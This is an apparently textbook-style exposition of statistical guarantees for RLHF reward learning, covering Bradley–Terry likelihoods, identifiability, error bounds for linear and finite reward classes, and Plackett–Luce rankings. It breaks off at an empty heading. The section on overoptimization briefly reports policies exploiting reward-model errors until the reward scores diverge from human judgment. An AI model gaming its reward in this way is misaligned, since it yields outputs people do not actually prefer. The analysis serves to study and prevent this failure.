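# Statistical guarantees for reward learning from human preference feedback

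## Preference data, the Bradley–Terry model and what a guarantee states

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system when nobody can write down a formula for good output. People look at two outputs and pick the better one. A program fits a numerical score, the reward, to many such choices, and further training then pushes the system towards outputs with high scores. Researchers have used the method in robotics and game playing, and developers use it to turn language models into assistants. The statistical theory of RLHF consists of theorems about how many choices it takes to estimate the reward, which outputs people have to compare, and how far the trained system may fall short of the best one. Nearly all of these theorems start from the same simple model of how people choose.

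### From comparisons to a policy

Much of the theory addresses the procedure OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number r(x, y) to each prompt x and response y. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the language model to raise that number on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

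The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the stages of this recipe as standard. One change is the source of the labels, which, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), now come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a preference comparison from the public PRISM dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer. The comparison records the prompt, both responses and the person's choice, but not how strong the preference was.

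In the language of the theory, the language model is a policy π, a rule that gives a probability π(y | x) to each response. The model before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref, and it often generated the compared responses too. The last stage then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r̂ is the fitted reward, x comes from the prompt distribution and y from the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. Without this KL penalty, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training may exploit errors in the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the penalty two jobs: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single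 kind of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. The objective has an exact solution, which direct preference optimization later puts to use.

### The likelihood of a set of choices

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden true reward r*(x, y), and that

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

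In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two options is the log odds that the first is preferred to the second. If the rewards are equal, each option is preferred half the time. An option whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had the same reward gap and labelers chose independently under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate would mean the better response wins about 84% of the time, a reward gap of roughly 1.6. Real gaps vary, so this estimate is rough, but it puts the typical comparison well inside the range where people's choices are noisy.

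To fit a reward function r, write Δᵢ for the difference r(xᵢ, yᵢ₁) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ₂) in comparison i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. The model gives the observed choice probability σ(Δᵢ) in the one case and 1 − σ(Δᵢ) in the other. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood:

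L(r) = − Σᵢ [ oᵢ log σ(Δᵢ) + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − σ(Δᵢ)) ].

This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with a reward difference where the usual score would stand. Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), both cases collapse into one once each pair lists its winner y⁺ before its loser y⁻:

L(r) = − Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ).

The function in the chosen class with the smallest L is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). A linear reward has the form r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d known features and θ is a list of weights. In that case Δᵢ is the dot product of θ and a difference in features, and fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression on those differences. In a language model, the features are usually the network's last internal representation of the text. Liu and colleagues list its length as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter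 LLaMA and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3.

The independence assumption is already doubtful in the original method, because a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all from one person judging one prompt. When the developers shuffled these pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch.

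### Only differences within a prompt leave a trace

The example has two prompts, a factual question and a request for a story, with two responses each. The last column shows the rewards after subtracting 5 from each reward under the question and adding 4 to each reward under the story request.

| Prompt | Response | Reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A | 2 | −3 |
| Question | B | 1 | −4 |
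| Story | C | 0 | 4 |
| Story | D | −2 | 2 |

A leads B by 1 in both columns, so it wins 73% of the time in either case. C leads D by 2 in both and wins 88% of the time. The likelihood depends only on these differences, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the columns. But whether answer A is better than story C depends on which column is used. In general, if people only compare responses to the same prompt, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) are indistinguishable for any function c of the prompt alone.

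The ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy. Every policy receives the same prompts, so the shift changes each policy's expected reward by the same amount, the average of c(x), and does not change the KL penalty. The ambiguity does matter to anyone who reads a reward score as an absolute grade, for instance by applying one quality threshold to all prompts. Developers set the zero by convention. In InstructGPT, for example, the human demonstrations have an average score of 0. This fixes one overall constant but not the separate constant for each prompt.

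Enough data would reveal the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward would raise the probability of choosing A from 73% to 88%. This is possible because people's choices are noisy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons with logistic noise reveal how large reward differences are, while noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards.

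Knowing the order of people's preferences between outcomes is not always enough to identify the better policy. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first is ten times better on average, but a judge who never errs would pick the second in 90% of comparisons. The theory therefore relies on an exact model of human error, and human labels depart from that model in ways that need separate treatment.

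### One response or a whole trajectory

Most theorems for language models assume a contextual bandit setting. A prompt x comes from a fixed distribution, the policy gives one response y, the response receives the true reward r*(x, y), and the episode ends. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected true reward. The suboptimality of a learned policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is a comparison policy, usually the best one.

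The more general setting is the episodic decision process, in which an agent passes through H steps. At each step it sees a state and takes an action, and the environment moves it, perhaps at random, to a new state. The full record is a trajectory, and people compare two trajectories by their total reward. Modeling a robot's movements requires this setting. Text generation also fits it, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. But the environment only appends the token, and the reward model scores only the finished response, so one can treat the response as a single action and return to the bandit. Comparing complete trajectories adds a further ambiguity about which step earned the reward, because reward can be moved between steps without changing any choice, as long as the differences between the totals stay the same.

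An offline learner works from a fixed dataset of comparisons. An online learner picks new pairs as it goes and is usually evaluated by regret, the suboptimality summed over the rounds. InstructGPT is close to offline, since most of its comparisons came from the supervised models, with some from later policies. Online theory also counts interactions with the environment separately from human judgments, because a human judgment is harder to obtain than a simulated step. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) calls the number of interactions sample complexity and the number of human judgments query complexity.

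The theory began in the online setting with dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed menu and sees only which one wins. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) surveyed this problem in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to trajectories, with an asymptotic regret guarantee. Xu and colleagues then proved the first finite-sample guarantees, for the tabular case, where one can list all states and actions. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) used the logistic choice model with a trajectory score linear in known features, and *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) extended the analysis to general function classes. In 2023 research turned to the offline problem, which is closer to how developers train language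 models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treated linear rewards, and *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) treated general rewards.

### Reading a bound

A central result of Zhu and colleagues shows what such a guarantee looks like. In simplified form, for a linear reward in the bandit setting: with probability at least 1 − δ,

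J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C · κ · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) · ‖ Σ_D^(−1/2) ( E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v ) ‖.

The left side is the suboptimality, the average true reward lost over prompts by using π̂ instead of π*, and the right side is an upper bound on it. The bound holds "with probability at least 1 − δ" over the randomness in the human choices. With δ = 0.05, if one repeatedly showed people the same pairs and retrained each time, the inequality would fail in at most one run in twenty.

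Under the root, n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. The root grows with d because each feature adds an unknown weight to estimate, and quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. Raising the confidence level has little effect when d is in the thousands, because lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 6.9.

C is an unspecified constant. The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′, the reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope, over the allowed reward differences. It is large when some differences are so big that the choice is almost certain and the votes carry little information. The final factor is a coverage coefficient, which grows when π* favours responses whose features are poorly covered by the comparisons. In it, Σ_D is the data covariance, the average outer product of the feature differences between compared responses,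 and v is a fixed reference vector, which is allowed because only differences matter. The bound holds only if π̂ is chosen by pessimism, which ranks policies by the lowest value consistent with the data.

With 4,096 features and 33,000 independent comparisons, the square root is about 0.35. The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so κ is at least 4, and the product is at least 1.4 before multiplying by C and the coverage factor. That is close to the gap of 1.6 estimated above for a typical pair of responses, so the bound is weak as a certificate for a particular model. It is useful because a developer can see from the form of the right side what to change and how much the change should help.

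The left side can vary as well. Some newer theorems subtract each policy's KL penalty from its expected reward before comparing the two policies, which makes the problem easier. For offline data that cover one good policy, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a sample complexity of order 1/ε for reaching accuracy ε on the penalized objective, compared with 1/ε² in ordinary reinforcement learning.

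### Predicting choices, recovering rewards, choosing a policy

A theorem or an experiment can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the dataset only ever compares the first with the second. A reward model that assigns 2, 1 and 5 predicts every such choice as well as anyone could. The policy that maximizes it picks the third response, the worst of the lot. Now suppose instead that the model assigns 0.2, 0.1 and 0. It puts the first response's chance of beating the second at 52% when the truth is 73%, and its rewards are off by a factor of ten, but the policy that maximizes it is optimal. (With a KL penalty the factor of ten would bite, because shrinking the reward has the same effect as raising β.)

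Skalse and colleagues state the general condition that data suffice for a purpose when all the reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same answer. Choosing a policy can therefore require less than full recovery of the reward, but it can also require more than accurate prediction on familiar pairs, because optimization favors high-scoring responses, including those that nobody compared.

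Early experiments showed this gap. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained summarizers against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labelers at first liked the summaries better. Then quality fell while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, a common test of a reward model, does not reliably predict how severe this overoptimization will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found clearly different degrees of overoptimization among reward models of similar accuracy.

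More data of the same kind may not help either. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four responses and a fixed way of sampling pairs. In this problem, the policy that maximizes the MLE reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons people make.

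## Estimation error of linear reward models

Zhu and colleagues simulated their four-response problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, running it 100 times at each size. The error of the maximum likelihood reward shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but the policy that maximized this reward still performed poorly. This can happen because the error was averaged over the compared pairs, while the policy can choose other responses. Lemma 3.1 of the same paper guarantees that this average error shrinks, and its proof shows what the average leaves out.

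### The model and the bound

Suppose the true reward is linear, r*(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y), with d known features and unknown weights θ*. For a language model, this means freezing the network and training only its last layer. OpenAI trained the whole network for InstructGPT's reward model, so fixed features are a simplification, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that θ* has norm at most B, and they define the MLE θ̂ as the weight vector within that bound that best fits the data.

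Write uᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ₁) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ₂) for the feature difference in comparison i. The data covariance is

Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ.

If h = θ̂ − θ* is the error in the weights, then h·uᵢ is the error in the predicted reward gap of pair i. The squared weighted norm of h is the average square of these errors:

hᵀ Σ_D h = (1/n) Σᵢ (h·uᵢ)².

Lemma 3.1 holds for any λ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√( hᵀ (Σ_D + λI) h ) ≤ C · √( κ² (d + log(1/δ)) / n + λB² ).

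Here, I is the identity matrix, C is an unspecified constant, and κ is the curvature constant, which Zhu and colleagues write as 1/γ. The developer fixes the pairs in advance and may choose them in any way that does not depend on the answers.

### Proof in three steps

**Curvature.** Let ℓ be the negative log-likelihood divided by n. The functions −log σ(t) and −log(1 − σ(t)) have the same second derivative, σ′(t), so the labels drop out of the matrix of second derivatives:

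∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(θ·uᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ.

By the definition of κ, every slope σ′(θ·uᵢ) is at least 1/κ. The curvature of the loss along h is therefore at least hᵀΣ_D h / κ. Writing g for the gradient of ℓ at θ*, Taylor's theorem gives

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + g·h + hᵀΣ_D h / (2κ).

The loss rises quadratically as θ̂ moves away from θ* along directions in which the compared items differ, but it is flat along directions in which no compared pair differs.

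**Gradient.** At the true weights the gradient is not zero, because people's choices are noisy. If pᵢ is the true probability that the first response wins comparison i, then

g = −(1/n) Σᵢ (oᵢ − pᵢ) uᵢ.

Each oᵢ − pᵢ has mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4. The useful way to measure g is with the inverse of A = Σ_D + λI. The labels are independent, so the cross terms average out, and

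E[ gᵀA⁻¹g ] ≤ (1/(4n²)) Σᵢ uᵢᵀA⁻¹uᵢ = trace(A⁻¹Σ_D) / (4n) ≤ d / (4n).

The last inequality holds because A⁻¹Σ_D has d eigenvalues, each of the form m/(m + λ) ≤ 1, where m is an eigenvalue of Σ_D. The bound therefore depends on the dimension but not on the choice of pairs. Frequent comparisons along a direction make the gradient noisier there, but A⁻¹ cancels the effect. A standard tail inequality for quadratic forms extends the result from the average to a high-probability bound, so that gᵀA⁻¹g is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

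**Combination.** The MLE fits the data at least as well as the truth does, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*). Put this into the curvature inequality, and write s² = hᵀAh and G² = gᵀA⁻¹g. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

hᵀΣ_D h ≤ −2κ g·h ≤ 2κGs.

Both θ̂ and θ* have length at most B, so h has length at most 2B. Adding λ times the squared length of h to both sides gives s² ≤ 2κGs + 4λB², and solving for s gives

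s ≤ 2κG + 2B√λ.

Inserting the bound on G proves the lemma.

The argument still works when some of its assumptions are relaxed. If training stops at a loss within ε of the minimum, the squared error grows by a term of order κε. If people compare whole trajectories, uᵢ becomes the difference between the two summed feature lists, and the steps are the same. However, κ is larger because total rewards differ by more.

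### The role of λ

The analysis uses λ to make A invertible when Σ_D has a zero eigenvalue, but the training loss does not contain it. Zero eigenvalues are normal for a large model with little data. For example, 1,000 comparisons of responses with 4,096 features give Σ_D at least 3,096 zero eigenvalues.

Adding λI acts like a little extra data in every direction, but it also adds the term λB² under the root. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = κ²(d + log(1/δ))/(B²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal. With this choice, the lemma limits the error along an uncompared direction to a constant times B. A bound of this order already follows from θ̂ and θ* having length at most B, so the lemma is informative only in directions that the data cover.

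Uncovered directions are dangerous when the available responses differ along them but the compared responses did not. Others are harmless, such as the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt, because only differences between responses to the same prompt matter.

### An example with 900 and 100 comparisons

Suppose there are two features and the true weights are θ* = (1, 1). The feature difference is (1, 0) in 900 comparisons and (0, 1) in another 100. The better response therefore wins each comparison with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and the slope of the logistic curve at that point is σ′(1) = 0.197.

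For a direction with m comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is approximately 1/√(0.197m). This gives 0.075 for the first weight and 0.226 for the second. The data covariance is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so the directions add

0.9 × 0.075² ≈ 0.0051 and 0.1 × 0.226² ≈ 0.0051

to the expected squared weighted norm. The second weight is three times as uncertain, but its error counts for a ninth as much. The two effects cancel exactly, as they did in the gradient step of the proof.

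A policy does not apply these weights. Suppose it must choose between response P, with features (1.2, 0), and response Q, with features (0, 1). Their true rewards are 1.2 and 1, so P is better. The table shows how often Q would have the higher estimated reward, and what would change if the same 1,000 comparisons were split evenly. It assumes the errors are normally distributed.

| Comparisons in each direction | Standard errors | Expected squared weighted norm | Chance of choosing Q |
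|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.075 and 0.226 | 0.0102 | 21% |
| 500 and 500 | 0.101 and 0.101 | 0.0102 | 10% |

By the measure in Lemma 3.1 the two datasets are equally good, yet one leads to the wrong choice twice as often.

To bound the error in a particular reward difference a·θ, one has to convert from the weighted norm, again by Cauchy–Schwarz:

|h·a| ≤ √(hᵀΣ_D h) · √(aᵀΣ_D⁻¹a).

The last factor is 1.05 for a = (1, 0) and 3.16 for a = (0, 1). It produces the coverage coefficient in the previous section's policy bound, and the pessimistic policy subtracts a penalty proportional to it.

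If we add a third feature that never differs between compared responses, Σ_D gets a third diagonal entry of 0. Changing the third weight then affects neither the fit to the data nor the weighted norm, so the conversion factor for that direction is infinite. A policy can exploit whatever value the weight has after training, as with the response that nobody compared in the previous section's example.

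Even when the estimate is unique, it can strongly favor the worse response on some prompts. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with N prompts and two responses to each. The feature difference between the first and second responses is (1, 0) on all prompts but one, and (−1/2, √3/2) on the remaining prompt. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt. If all T labels come from the first N − 1 prompts and favor the better response, the best-fitting weights of length at most α are (α, 0). These weights rank the responses correctly on those N − 1 prompts but put the worse response ahead by α/2 on the remaining one. With α = 2 log(N − 1), this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N.

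Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the loss in their example is only log(N − 1)/N, which is negligible when N is large. The example therefore shows a risk for prompts that are rare, or more common in use than in the data, but not for average quality on familiar prompts.

A better estimator would not remove the difficulty. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proves a lower bound for a case where only one of T comparisons gives information about the relevant direction. In that case, every algorithm has at least a constant expected regret on some reward function, however large T is.

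### The tabular case and the comparison graph

Lemma 3.1 generalizes an older theorem about ranking a fixed list of items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives each of d items its own unknown score, and the items share no features. This is a linear model in which the feature vector of item j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The feature difference between items j and k then has a 1 in position j, a −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere.

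The items and comparisons form a graph, with an edge between any two items that somebody compared. Σ_D is the Laplacian matrix of this graph, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. The weighted norm becomes

hᵀΣ_D h = sum over compared pairs (j, k) of (share of comparisons on the pair) × (hⱼ − hₖ)².

For scores in a bounded range, Shah and colleagues proved that the MLE has an expected squared weighted error of order d/n. They also proved a minimax lower bound, which shows that every estimator has an error of at least order d/n for some scores in that range. The rate in Lemma 3.1 is therefore the best possible in n and d, though the upper and lower bounds depend differently on the range of the scores. The d/n rate holds for every connected graph.

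In the ordinary, unweighted norm the graph matters a great deal. The upper bound there is of order d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplacian. It has the role that the entry 0.1 had in the two-feature example. Shah and colleagues worked out the consequences for standard designs:

| Which pairs people compare | Squared error in the ordinary norm |
|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | order d²/n, the best possible |
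| Every item against one central item | order d²/n |
| Only neighbors in a line | between order d³/n and d⁴/n |
| All pairs within two halves, with one pair linking them | between order d³/n and d⁴/n |

The line does badly because the gap between its two ends is the sum of d − 1 separately estimated gaps, and their errors accumulate. For 100 items, a line needs at least on the order of 100 times as many comparisons as the best designs to reach the same accuracy. Comparing every item with one central item is as accurate, up to a constant factor, as comparing all pairs, which suggests that a single baseline response can be an efficient reference point.

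If the graph splits into separate pieces, the comparisons don't determine the scores in one piece relative to those in another. This always happens with language-model data in tabular form, because people compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt is its own piece. A tabular reward would have to be learned separately for every prompt. The linear model uses the same d weights for all prompts, so a comparison on one prompt gives information about the others. The example of Das and colleagues shows the risk of sharing weights in this way.

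Even when the graph is connected, the comparisons determine the scores only up to an additive constant, since adding the same number to every score changes no comparison. Shah and colleagues fix this constant by requiring the scores to sum to zero, and the bound then holds with λ = 0. Zhu and colleagues impose the same constraint on θ in the linear model, although the proof above doesn't use it.

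### Rankings of several responses

For rankings such as those that InstructGPT's labelers gave, the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model is the Plackett–Luce model. A person picks the best of K responses, each with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, then picks the best of the remaining K − 1 in the same way, and so on. The probability of a ranking is the product of these choice probabilities:

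P(y₁ first, y₂ second, …, y_K last) = Πⱼ e^(r(yⱼ)) / ( e^(r(yⱼ)) + e^(r(yⱼ₊₁)) + … + e^(r(y_K)) ).

One can fit the reward by maximizing this likelihood directly. OpenAI instead split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair, as though the pairs were independent. They are not, but under Plackett–Luce each pair on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards, so the true reward still minimizes the expected loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that the weighted error of both estimators shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of rankings and the weighting matrix Σ_D averages over all the pairs within them.

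Their bound is smaller for the split version, because the bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K⁴ under the root, or 6,561 for nine responses. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra factor to a loose analysis and instead compare the estimators in the limit of many rankings. There the full likelihood has the smaller variance, as maximum likelihood does in general when its model is correct.

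They checked this prediction with simulated rankings of K = 4 and K = 9 responses. They drew three features and the true weights from a Gaussian distribution and varied the number of rankings from 10 to 500. Both estimators converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and the gap was wider for K = 9. They generated the rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, so the results confirm the efficiency claim under that model but do not test whether people rank this way.

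The advantage can be calculated exactly in the simple case where all K responses have equal rewards and each has its own score. The limiting variance of a score difference is then proportional to (K − 1)/(K − H) for the full likelihood, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and to 4(K + 1)/(3K) for the split version. Splitting therefore needs about 6% more rankings to match the full likelihood's precision at K = 4, and 14% more at K = 9. This modest loss helps explain why OpenAI's shortcut worked.

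The same calculation shows that, with the full likelihood, one ranking of K equally good responses carries as much information as 2(K − H) independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. For nine responses, that is about 12 comparisons, although the ranking contains 36 pairs. Using the number of pairs as n in Lemma 3.1 would, in this case, overstate the information in the data threefold.

### Later refinements

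The proof of Lemma 3.1 replaces each slope σ′ by the minimum, 1/κ, and so treats every comparison as if it were the least informative one allowed. In the example with 900 and 100 comparisons, let B = √2, the length of θ*. Then κ is 6.4 and G is typically 0.020, so the inequality s ≤ 2κG gives a bound of 0.25, while the actual root-mean-square error is 0.10.

Das and colleagues reduce this loss by keeping the slopes. They weight each comparison by σ′ at its estimated reward difference, and use |σ″| ≤ σ′ to control how far the slopes at the estimate can differ from those at the true parameter. The resulting error bound contains a power of B instead of κ. Converting it to the unweighted covariance of the feature differences introduces a factor of √κ, where Lemma 3.1 has κ. This difference is large when rewards vary widely, because κ grows exponentially with the reward scale. They apply the bound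 to a learner that chooses its own comparisons, and they believe that √κ cannot be improved when the goal is to maximize the reward itself rather than the probability of winning.

Lemma 3.1 also relies on the limit B. Without it, a best-fitting θ may not exist. If some θ predicts every label correctly, doubling it always increases the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum. Such a θ always exists when the feature differences are linearly independent, as they usually are when there are fewer comparisons than features. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, study when the unrestricted MLE exists and how well it then predicts. A classical result is that, for a fixed number of features and n going to infinity, its expected log loss exceeds the best possible by at most (d + 2 log(1/δ))/n with probability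 at least 1 − δ. This asymptotic bound does not depend on κ, but it does not specify how large n must be. Chardon and colleagues prove sharp finite-sample guarantees for Gaussian features, for which earlier bounds already grew only polynomially with the length of θ*. If one assumes only that the features have light tails, some exponential dependence on that length is unavoidable.

The dimension d can also be reduced. The trace in the gradient step is at most the dimension of the subspace that the feature differences span, so if that subspace has 300 dimensions, 300 replaces 4,096. A larger reduction is possible if most of the true weights are zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that only k of the d weights, at unknown positions, are nonzero. The best achievable squared weighted error then falls from order d/n to order k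 log(d/k)/n, and the paper proves matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed reward scale.

The estimator that attains this rate has to search through all sets of k features, which is infeasible for large d. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights makes the problem tractable and gives a nearly matching error bound of order k log(d)/n, provided that no small group of features is nearly redundant in the data. Without that condition, the bound weakens to order √(k log(d)/n).

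Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 2,048 features in its last layer. With the rest of the network frozen, the penalty raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3%. On one dataset, the fitted reward used 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. If human preferences depended on 4.5% of the features, k log(d/k) would be about 285, a seventh of d, but the rising share makes it doubtful that they depend on so few. Since the penalty was set to weaken as the data grew, the small number of features used may reflect the penalty more than the preferences. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network, so that the features could adapt to the task, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.9%.

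These results all concern errors from noisy labels. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use the same linear rewards to study the error that comes from training the policy on a finite set of prompts. They assume that the true rewards are available and prove that the suboptimality on the KL-penalized objective shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompts. This n and the n in Lemma 3.1 are separate sample sizes, and a system that learns its reward from people and then trains on sampled prompts is subject to both errors.

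## General and neural reward classes

The bounds for linear rewards depend on d, the number of fixed features. When training changes the whole network, as it did for InstructGPT's reward model, another measure of complexity must replace d. In the simplest case, this measure is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions.

### A finite class, step by step

Suppose the reward model is chosen from a finite class R of |R| functions that includes the true reward r* (realizability). Let pᵢ be the true probability that the first response wins comparison i, and let qᵢ be the same probability under a candidate r. The likelihood ratio Lᵢ is the probability of the observed choice under r divided by its probability under r*.

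The average of Lᵢ over the randomness of the choice is 1 for every candidate, so it cannot tell good candidates from bad ones. The square root is more useful, because its average falls below 1 whenever r and r* disagree:

E[√Lᵢ] = √(pᵢqᵢ) + √((1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)) = 1 − hᵢ/2,

where hᵢ = (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² + (√(1 − pᵢ) − √(1 − qᵢ))² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions. The choices are independent, so the product of all the √Lᵢ has an average of at most exp(−½ Σᵢ hᵢ).

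By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Set k = |R|/δ and add up the failure probabilities of the |R| candidates. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every r in the class satisfies

½ Σᵢ log Lᵢ ≤ log(|R|/δ) − ½ Σᵢ hᵢ.

The MLE r̂ fits the data at least as well as r* does, so for r̂ the left side is at least zero. This gives Σᵢ hᵢ ≤ 2 log(|R|/δ). A squared difference in probability is never larger than hᵢ, so if p̂ᵢ is the probability under r̂,

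Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² ≤ 2 log(|R|/δ).

The limit on the total does not grow with n, so the average squared error in choice probability shrinks as 1/n.

The mean value theorem turns errors in probability into errors in reward. Let Δ̂ᵢ and Δ*ᵢ be the reward differences in comparison i under r̂ and r*. Then p̂ᵢ − pᵢ equals Δ̂ᵢ − Δ*ᵢ times the slope of the logistic curve at some point between them, and that slope is at least 1/κ. Squaring gives

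(1/n) Σᵢ (Δ̂ᵢ − Δ*ᵢ)² ≤ 2κ² log(|R|/δ) / n.

This bound has the same form as Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues, with log|R| in place of d. If the pairs are random draws from a fixed distribution, averaging over pairs as well as choices in the same proof gives the same bound on the expected squared error for a new pair from that distribution.

For a million candidate reward functions, 10,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and reward differences of at most 1, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.06 in choice probability and 0.30 in reward difference. With a trillion candidates, the bound on the reward-difference error rises only to 0.40. Networks with 7 billion 16-bit weights also form a finite class, but the logarithm of its size is about 78 billion, so the bound becomes informative only beyond about a trillion comparisons.

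### One factor of κ or two

Published versions of this argument differ in their constants. Zhan and colleagues keep the κ² that comes from squaring the mean value theorem. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has rewards between 0 and 1, uses 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18 as the smallest slope, and obtains

Σᵢ (Δ̂ᵢ − Δ*ᵢ)² ≤ 2e log(|R|/δ).

Two factors are missing here. The first is a 2 in front of log(|R|/δ), which is lost because the proof treats the average of Lᵢ as if it were the average of √Lᵢ. The 2 is necessary in general. Near even odds, a given wrong function fits the data better than the truth with probability about exp(−S/2), where S is its total squared error in probability. In a large class of unrelated functions, some wrong function therefore tends to fit better than the truth until S reaches about 2 log|R|. The second missing factor comes from a square, since the mean value theorem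 gives (2e)² ≈ 30, not 2e ≈ 5.4. With both corrections, the constant is 59.

A different last step does leave a single κ. The mean value theorem treats an error of 0.01 in probability as equally hard to detect everywhere, but it is much easier to detect near 99% than near 50%, because near-certain choices vary less. The distance hᵢ accounts for this. Comparing it with the reward difference directly gives hᵢ ≥ (2/π²)(Δ̂ᵢ − Δ*ᵢ)²/κ, and so

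Σᵢ (Δ̂ᵢ − Δ*ᵢ)² ≤ π²κ log(|R|/δ).

When reward differences are at most 1, the constant π²κ is 50, a negligible improvement over 2κ². When they can reach 5, π²κ is about 1,500 and 2κ² is about 45,000. The greedy-sampling theorem fixes the reward range, so the correction multiplies the required number of comparisons by a constant and does not change the 1/ε rate.

### Infinite classes

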